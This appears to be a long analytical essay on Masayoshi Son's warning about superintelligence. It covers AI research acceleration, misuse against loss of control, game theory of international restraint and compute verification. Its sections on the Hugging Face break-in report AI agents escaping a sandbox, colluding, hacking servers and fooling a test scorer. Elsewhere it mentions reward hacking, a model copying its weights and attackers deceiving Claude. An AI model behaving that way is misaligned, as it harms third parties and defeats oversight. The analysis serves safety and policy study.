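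Two months later, OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Progress was fast, but results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model. A system with gaps like these does not meet Bostrom's definition, however fast it works.

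An agent that succeeds at 46% of short tasks is also far from being able to design a model. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row, and the agent had to get every one right at the first attempt, it would succeed about once in 2,400 tries. Real agents do better than this because they can notice mistakes and try again, but a long project still demands high reliability. OpenAI's figures also cover only the tasks that its researchers chose to give to agents. The success rate could rise without any progress in the models as researchers learn what agents are good at. It could also understate progress if researchers give better agents harder work.

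So the first premise is partly true and becoming more so. Agents still cannot do all of the work, which includes choosing what to work on.

#### Is AI research speeding up?

The best evidence on the second premise comes from METR. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

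The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica writes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI is easiest to train and test.

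METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. The assessment also notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Still, a real acceleration is the most likely explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but the internal models rule this out. The evidence deserves some extra weight because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a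 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. In a filing for its share sale a few days earlier, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

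#### Will the acceleration continue?

Much less is known about the third premise. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, sooner than Son's forecast. But whether it compounds is disputed, and one doubling of the pace, measured once at one company, could be the start of either series of numbers above.

Sceptics mostly dispute the fourth premise. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI research needs both clever researchers and computing power for experiments. A company that gained a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips. The new researchers would have to wait for them, and each would add less than the one before.

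Amdahl's law quantifies this objection. If AI did half of the research process instantly and the other half stayed the same, research would go only twice as fast until something sped up the other half. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the process instantly. Research measured at twice its former speed could therefore be on its way to an explosion or about to level off. OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It wrote in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

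Those who expect an explosion reply that bottlenecks change. AI might find experiments that need fewer chips or get more out of existing chips, and it keeps taking over steps that people used to do. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence against Erdil's view, but it is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz notes. A year is also short compared with the several years it takes to build new chip factories and power stations, so a shortage of either might not show up in METR's data yet.

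Son's economic forecasts are hard to reconcile with his expectation of superintelligence within two years. If machines far more intelligent than any person arrive by 2028 and then build still better ones, a fifth of the world economy by 2040 seems a small share. His estimate of almost $5 trillion a year for data centres, chips and power also suggests that he expects progress to depend on things people have to build, which is closer to Erdil's view than to Good's.

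## What "the wrong hands" covers and what it leaves out

Taken plainly, Son's phrase "the wrong hands" means misuse, or people using AI to do harm. A fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it write begging letters to pensioners, and a terrorist would misuse a superintelligence by having it design a virus. In both cases the AI does what its user asks. AI can also do harm that nobody asked for, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers.

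### Misuse, accident and loss of control

More than 100 experts helped to prepare the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers evidence up to December 2025. The report sorts the risks of AI into malicious use (or misuse), malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. Malfunctions happen when AI systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters" (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*).

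Malfunctions include two very different things. In an accident, the system does its job badly. It invents a drug dose, for example, or writes code with a security hole. In a loss of control, the system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and it may do so very competently. One way to tell them apart from misuse is to ask whose aim the harm serves. Misuse serves the user's aim and an accident serves nobody's, while a loss of control serves an aim that the system has and its operators don't share. (An aim in this sense needs no feelings or awareness. It is enough that the system keeps working towards a result and finds ways around obstacles.)

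A system can acquire such an aim by learning the wrong goal in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could tell the difference until the coin moved.

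Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. They treat the unwanted behaviour of present systems separately, because an agent can act against its operators' instructions for a week and still be easy to switch off.

Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might order a system to escape human oversight, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. If the system escaped, the person who gave the order might have no more power over it than anyone else.

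It is less clear whether "the wrong hands" includes those who use AI lawfully. A government or company could use AI, without breaking any law, to become so powerful that nobody can check it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions concentration of power in a foreword to the safety report, but none of the report's eight chapters on particular risks is about it.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. In July he said that science cannot yet rule out a catastrophe caused either by AI itself or by "malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Taken literally, Son's phrase "the wrong hands" covers only a catastrophe caused by malicious users.

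### Power and motive

The argument behind the phrase is roughly that a very capable AI system gives great power to whoever directs it, and that some people would use that power to do great harm. It also assumes that these people will be able to get such a system and that other people's defences will not stop them. If any of these claims is false, the danger is much smaller.

The best evidence that AI gives its users power comes from computer security. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said that attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins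 succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

Power over computers does not automatically bring power over anything else. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests were inconclusive and could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much the material obstacles still hold people back. A superintelligence would probably be better at getting around them, for instance by hiring people who don't know what they are working on.

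Some people already misuse AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, although Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has good figures on how common this is. Most of these people want money or to humiliate someone, while state-backed hackers mostly want secrets. Very few people want to kill at random on a large scale.

Such people do exist. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained chemists, and in 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Two years earlier they had sprayed anthrax over part of the city but infected nobody because they had grown a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake an expert adviser might have pointed out.

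Such groups are rare, but that is less reassuring when a tool has many users. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025. If one in ten million of them, to use an invented fraction, wanted to kill on Aum's scale, that would be 70 people. Safeguards therefore have to work against even very unusual users.

### How people get hold of a model

Would-be attackers can steal a model, download one that its developer has published, or simply open an account.

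A thief would go after the weights, the tuned numbers that make a model work. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most skilled and best-funded attackers, and expect some of the necessary protection to take years.

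In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for everything they knew about hostile attempts to obtain model weights. 中财网's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, still describes the theft of complete weights as fairly rare. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a company has little reason to announce such a theft and might never notice it. But a thief also needs chips to run the model. A state has them, whereas a criminal would have to rent or steal them.

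Outsiders can gain access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. In 2026 a group got into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected companies for testing. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which draws on Bloomberg, the group guessed the model's online location and used access that one member had through contract work. Anthropic can shut such a group out once it notices, which it could not do if the group had stolen the weights.

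Companies can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A keen customer might have as many, which may be one reason such copying is hard to spot. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six China-based firms had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copies may lack the originals' safeguards. These cases show how abilities spread, but not how they reach people who want to do harm, since a firm that copies a rival's product may only want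 to sell a cheaper one.

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download and run it, so nobody needs to steal it. Bengio and colleagues warn that users can remove such a model's safeguards fairly easily and that the developer cannot take the model back. Late in 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

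A one-year lag gives some protection. The length of tasks that agents can handle doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a model a year behind would manage tasks about a third as long. Defenders get the stronger model first and can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. But if the lag stayed the same, anyone could download a superintelligence about a year after the first company built one. To keep it out of the wrong hands, every developer near the frontier would have to stop publishing weights.

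That would have drawbacks, because open weights let researchers study a model, people in poorer countries adapt it to their own languages, and users keep private data on their own machines. Developers can also make open models safer before release by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, though the model may lose some useful knowledge.

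Most people who misuse AI need none of this, because an ordinary account is enough. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around the refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

The US government has begun to restrict this kind of access. It asked Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Both restrictions were temporary.

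### Whether defences would hold

It is much less certain that defences would fail. Attackers and defenders can both use AI, and Bengio and colleagues do not know which side will gain more. Some defences work whatever tools the attacker has. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and a hospital with offline backups can restore its records without paying a ransom. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work against attackers who use AI.

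Restrictions on AI can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, investigated the July 2026 attack on its servers, its staff first turned to frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence contained real attack code. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also meant that none of the passwords and keys in the evidence left the company's systems.

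Sam Altman defends broad access to AI. In an interview Politico published on the day of Son's speech, he said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for it (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). His position is reasonable if the bad things are scams or even costly break-ins, because societies can recover from those, but it is much harder to defend if one of them might be a plague. Son and Altman could both be right if Son meant future superintelligence and Altman meant the models people use now.

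### Four test cases

Most people probably imagine a criminal with a stolen model when they hear "the wrong hands". The criminal has no right to the model and wants to do harm, and better security at the company might have prevented both the theft and the harm. The argument about power, motive and access fits this case well, but unlike other forms of misuse, the use of a stolen frontier model has no confirmed examples.

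A government that uses its own model to repress its citizens is a harder case, because it may have bought the model legally and written the laws that permit its use. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 employees and an even larger number of informers to watch 16 million people. A government with capable AI could read and summarise every message in the country with far fewer staff, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

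Son's phrase could cover such a government, but somebody would have to decide which governments count as the wrong hands, and hardly any government would include itself. Son also wants countries to control the technology together, so the governments that might abuse it would be among those in control. Security against thieves doesn't help here, and might make matters worse by ensuring that only the government has the best model.

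Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to reduce storage costs, and the agent deletes the only backups. The owner meant no harm and had every right to use the agent. Such carelessness is common, partly because people tend to trust machines. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

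"The wrong hands" might include careless people, and Son's 2017 remark that there would be a risk "if we misuse it" can certainly mean carelessness. But carelessness needs a different remedy from terrorism, since warnings do not stop a terrorist. A careless user needs clearer warnings and an agent that asks before deleting anything.

The last case is a developer whose agents break the rules on their own. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026, and the company's account and an independent investigation describe it in unusual detail.

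### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack that was, in words quoted by DW, "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue suspected that the agents came from a frontier lab because they were so sophisticated. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It had tried to confine the agents to an isolated environment, but they got out.

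Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI found that they had also used accounts on four other services.

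The agents were trying to pass the test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break in the required way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions, in pursuit of a "rather narrow testing goal". Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues mention anyone telling the agents to attack Hugging Face.

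The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. They expected the results to help the other agents cheat, and Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

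The scale of the attack seems well established, but the account of the agents' reasons is less certain. The agents' transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They wrote that they could not rule out being misled by it. They also had no chance to question the other model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

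OpenAI bears much of the responsibility. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models in testing reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The AI car on Son's 2010 slide failed in the same way, but the agents' shortcut involved another company's servers.

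Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. OpenAI deactivated the prototype. It also suspended part of its training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

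The break-in was a loss of control in the broad sense, made possible by human mistakes, but it was temporary because people stopped the agents and switched off the model. Still, it makes part of the safety report look out of date. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work independently for as long as a lasting loss of control would require, because they lost track of their progress and failed to adapt to obstacles. Seven months later, hundreds of agents worked together for days and, in the investigators' view, achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone. Surviving a determined effort to shut them down would be much harder, and nothing in the incident suggests they could have done it.

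### The breaches behind Son's remark

Constantin writes that Bloomberg mentioned several breaches as background to Son's warning. The most prominent was the break-in at Hugging Face. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports others at Anthropic, whose models also got out of internal testing and hacked companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

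The OpenAI and Anthropic cases did not involve the wrong hands in any ordinary sense. The models were in the hands of the companies that built them, no thief or enemy agent was involved, and the staff were trying to measure a danger. The intrusion into Claude Mythos did involve the wrong hands, but there people broke in to reach a model, whereas "breaches by AI models" suggests that models did the breaking in.

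In fairness to Son, the breaches support his warning indirectly. They show what the agents could do while merely trying to pass a test, and a person who wanted to cause damage could have directed the same abilities at a hospital or a power company. A company that ignores an alert is arguably the wrong hands too, but if the phrase covers every owner whose system does harm, it no longer identifies who should be kept from the technology.

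"The wrong hands" is a poor description of the breaches, if Son did have them in mind. His reported remark about a far greater threat from powerful AI models fits them better.

### Why solving one problem leaves the other

Alignment offers no protection if the developers' aims are bad. A repressive government would want a well-aligned model, because an unreliable one might leak government files or refuse to draw up a list of dissidents. Alignment also helps little once a thief has the weights, since the thief can retrain the model to serve different aims.

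Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which stops some misuse by ordinary customers. But a model often can't tell who is asking or why. The attackers who posed as security testers got help from Claude, while Hugging Face's real security staff could not get help from the frontier models they tried. Making models refuse more requests would have stopped some of the attackers, but it would also have made the defenders' work even harder.

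Keeping models away from bad actors does not prevent loss of control either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype "not intended for release". No customer had access to it. Even if OpenAI had vetted every employee and blocked all unauthorized access, the agents would still have had the same task and the same incentive to cheat.

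Some measures help with both problems. A network that is hard to enter is often hard to leave, and a monitoring system that detects intruders may also detect an agent behaving like one. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied weights that the researchers had presented as its own to new servers when it had the opportunity. Outside the laboratory, the two problems could merge in this way, with stolen weights ending up on a server without a human thief. However, models could not yet do everything needed to copy themselves and keep running, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers.

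### Which danger to put first

There is a good case for starting with misuse. Criminals and spies already use AI, and they are a concern whatever goals machines might have. Experts disagree widely about lasting loss of control over AI. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Governments also know more about stopping people than about aligning machines, and they can use existing tools such as security standards, export rules and police work. Decisions about releasing model weights are also urgent, because a release can't be undone.

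A policy aimed only at bad actors tends to concentrate the strongest models in a few trusted organisations. That reduces theft and casual misuse, but it gives those organisations more power and does nothing about AI agents that misbehave inside them. A person who misuses AI can be caught, bribed or deposed, and will eventually die, but a lasting loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

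For today's models, misuse probably deserves more attention than loss of control, though a smaller share than it did before July 2026. For superintelligence, loss of control deserves more. The wrong-hands argument starts from the claim that a very capable system gives power to whoever directs it, which assumes somebody can direct it. If Son was right in Seoul that people cannot control AI, a superintelligence would be dangerous even with a careful and well-meaning owner.

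## Whether countries can cooperate on the danger

Son's second claim in Kyoto was that powerful AI threatens people more than people threaten one another, so countries must build trust and control it together. Even if he is right about the threat, his conclusion may not follow, because a shared danger gives every country a reason to want it gone but not necessarily a reason to help remove it.

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. Both superpowers supported it with vaccine and money through much of the Cold War, and by 1980 the disease was gone. Nearly every government also accepts that climate change is dangerous, yet the world emits far more carbon dioxide now than in 1992, when governments signed the UN's climate convention. Vaccination protects a country's people whatever its rivals do and gives those rivals no advantage, while a country that burns less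 coal bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with everybody.

AI resembles coal here, since the dangerous thing is also the profitable one, and a lead in AI may bring military power as well.

Cooperation also depends on which danger governments fear. If they fear misuse, each can regard the other as the wrong hands, which gives it a reason to build superintelligence first. If they fear losing control of the machine, building it first may leave a country in as much danger as its rival. Son's argument for cooperation therefore works better for loss of control, although "the wrong hands" describes misuse.

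### Trust in a game with two countries

A simple game shows when trust would be enough for countries to cooperate. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back until both know how to control it. The numbers below are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to the country choosing.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
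| **This country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

In this case, a country does better under joint restraint than by racing alone, because the winner of a race has to live with a machine it built in a hurry. The worst outcome for a country is to be left behind.

Let *p* be the probability this country assigns to the other one restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3. A country that puts the chance at 60% will therefore race, and one that puts it at 70% will hold back.

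In what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, both countries prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but they may still race because each distrusts the other. Son's appeal fits this game well because a little more trust on both sides could change the outcome without changing what either country wants.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, then racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust cannot solve it, because even a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

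A penalty can make restraint worthwhile again. If a country that races while the other restrains loses 2 points when caught, racing alone is worth 3 again, as in the first table. (No penalty applies when both race, because nobody would enforce the agreement.) But the penalty works only if the other country detects the cheating. If it does so with probability *d*, restraint pays when *p* is greater than 2/(1 + 2*d*). With certain detection the threshold is 2/3, as before. With a 75% chance of detection it rises to 80%, and with a 50% chance it reaches 100%, so no realistic amount of trust is enough. Doubling the penalty to 4 would bring the threshold back to 2/3 when the chance of detection is 50%.

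Fear of losing control also changes the numbers. Suppose racing alone would be worth 5 if all went well, but both governments believe that any race carries a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves the racers with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average and racing together 1.2, so restraint is the better choice once *p* passes about 55%. If they put the chance of disaster at 10%, racing alone is still worth 4.5, and racing is again the better choice however much they trust each other. Two governments could therefore agree with Son that the danger is real and race anyway, because they think a disaster is unlikely.

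Nobody knows the true payoffs, and leaders act on what they believe the payoffs to be. Trump's remark that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" suggests that he believes the payoff from racing alone is high.

Openness between rivals can increase the danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. In their model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. An agreement would need to let each side check that the others are keeping the rules without revealing exactly how far ahead anyone is.

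### What inspectors could detect

The usual proposal for a rule that countries could check is a limit on computing power. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and equipment on that scale is hard to hide. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for well over 100,000 American homes. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest AI data centres.

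Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are calculating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training runs. A country can use some of them, such as satellite images and customs records, without its rival's permission. Others require inspections of data centres and chip factories, or changes to the chips.

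In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors might check the calculations used to train an AI model. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep records of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would pick some chips, read their snapshots and check whether the declared run could have produced those weights. If the developer had secretly trained a larger model, its chips would have snapshots that did not match the declared run.

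Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1% of its chips for forbidden work and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those chips. That chance is nearly the same whether the site has 50,000 chips or 500,000. This assumes that the records are hard to fake and that the inspectors know about every chip.

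That second assumption is already doubtful. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle figure is enough for a very large training run. The United States had a strong interest in stopping this trade but could not estimate its size to within a factor of ten.

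Chips could help show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The test could show that a chip supposedly in Singapore isn't there, but it could not show which of two buildings in the same city the chip is in.

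*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to defeat several of them at once. But many of the devices do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined opponent. Each country would also worry that the other's inspectors were there to steal its models.

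Countries that limit the computing power used to train AI would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 12,500 two years later, and fewer than 2,000 after four years. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller sites. AI that speeds up AI research could make the requirement fall even faster.

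Inspections would need to be fast as well as accurate. Nuclear inspectors aim to discover missing plutonium before anyone can turn it into a bomb. If inspectors found a forbidden training run only after it had produced a superintelligence, the guilty country might be too powerful to punish, which would make the penalty in the game useless.

For now, countries could probably detect a huge secret data centre, but they could not reliably detect a forbidden run inside a declared one. An agreement would be safest if it began with what inspectors can already count.

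### What the countries endorsed in Kyoto

The Kyoto Vision is a single page about science policy and does not attempt any of this. Rønning (2026) writes in *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ*, an article for a Norwegian magazine about research, that its gold lettering makes it look a little like a diploma from a school ski race.

The declaration has three themes. The endorsing countries support new ways of organising and paying for research, such as prizes, quick grants and long awards. They promise to give scientists more access to AI tools, data, computing power and laboratories. They also want to invest in talented students and give young researchers more freedom. IANS summarises each theme in some detail but mentions no measures against misuse or loss of control, no body to oversee AI and no procedure for reporting accidents.

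In *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, a commentary for the Research on Research Institute, Curry (2026) calls the page "sensible, if rather innocuous" and notes that it contains no specific commitments. A government could therefore endorse it and change nothing without breaking a promise.

Besides the United States, the endorsers are Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. France and Canada are not on the list, nor are China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. The list may grow, since the Norwegian education ministry says the White House science office has told Norway that it can join later.

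China's absence matters most for Son's argument because an agreement to restrain frontier AI would have to include the countries most able to race to build it, and China is the main rival of the United States. Seventeen friendly governments can share telescopes and grants without China, but they cannot prevent a race to build frontier AI.

Researchers have criticised the Kyoto Vision for other reasons. Its language echoes *Science: A New Golden Age*, a 123-page report that Kratsios delivered to Trump in July. According to Rønning, the report proposes to send a smaller share of American research money through universities, rely less on peer review and give politicians more say over research. Germany's main research funder and its university rectors fear that the same ideas could weaken academic freedom. Annelin Eriksen, who heads the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters, wants Norway to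 reject the Kyoto Vision openly. Curry finds reasonable ideas in the report but objects that it neglects international collaboration, even though it is the basis for an international declaration.

Its supporters answer that research has changed and institutions have to catch up. Kratsios said that AI in science would be the greatest force in history for "democratising research". South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said it was time for a major shift in science policy, and 정 reports that his ministry plans to take a leading role in the cooperation that follows.

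The declaration leaves out AI safety. None of these critics objects to that, which is fair because nobody had presented it as a safety agreement. Son was therefore asking countries to control superintelligence together at a ceremony where they had agreed only to use more AI.

Governments have gone further before. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to work together on the risks. The United States, China and India all took part. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either.

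### Controls that governments impose alone

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments both showed they are willing to restrict AI, but they have acted mostly on their own and partly against each other.

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips, the H200. In June 2026 the American government began to restrict AI models as well. An executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored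 them on 1 July.

The episode is some evidence that a government can stop a frontier model. A single government department took two of the best models in the world off the market for nineteen days. If the United States agreed with another country to hold back a dangerous model, it would apparently have the means to do so.

It is unclear whether anyone else could verify this. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the arrangement works. If the United States withheld a model for safety, Chinese officials might be unable to tell whether it was really keeping the model for American use. A government that wants credit for restraint has to show others that it isn't racing.

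China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October, twelve days after Son's speech. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, even though the list is not final.

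The draft would probably not stop much misuse. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so it would hardly affect a fraudster abroad. The rules would do more to keep valuable know-how in China, just as American chip controls help keep it in the United States.

Export controls can make a later agreement harder to verify. As long as most advanced chips come from a few companies outside China, inspectors can count them as they leave the factory. But restricting China's access to those chips gives it more reason to build its own, in factories that foreign inspectors may never enter.

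### Washington and Beijing talk

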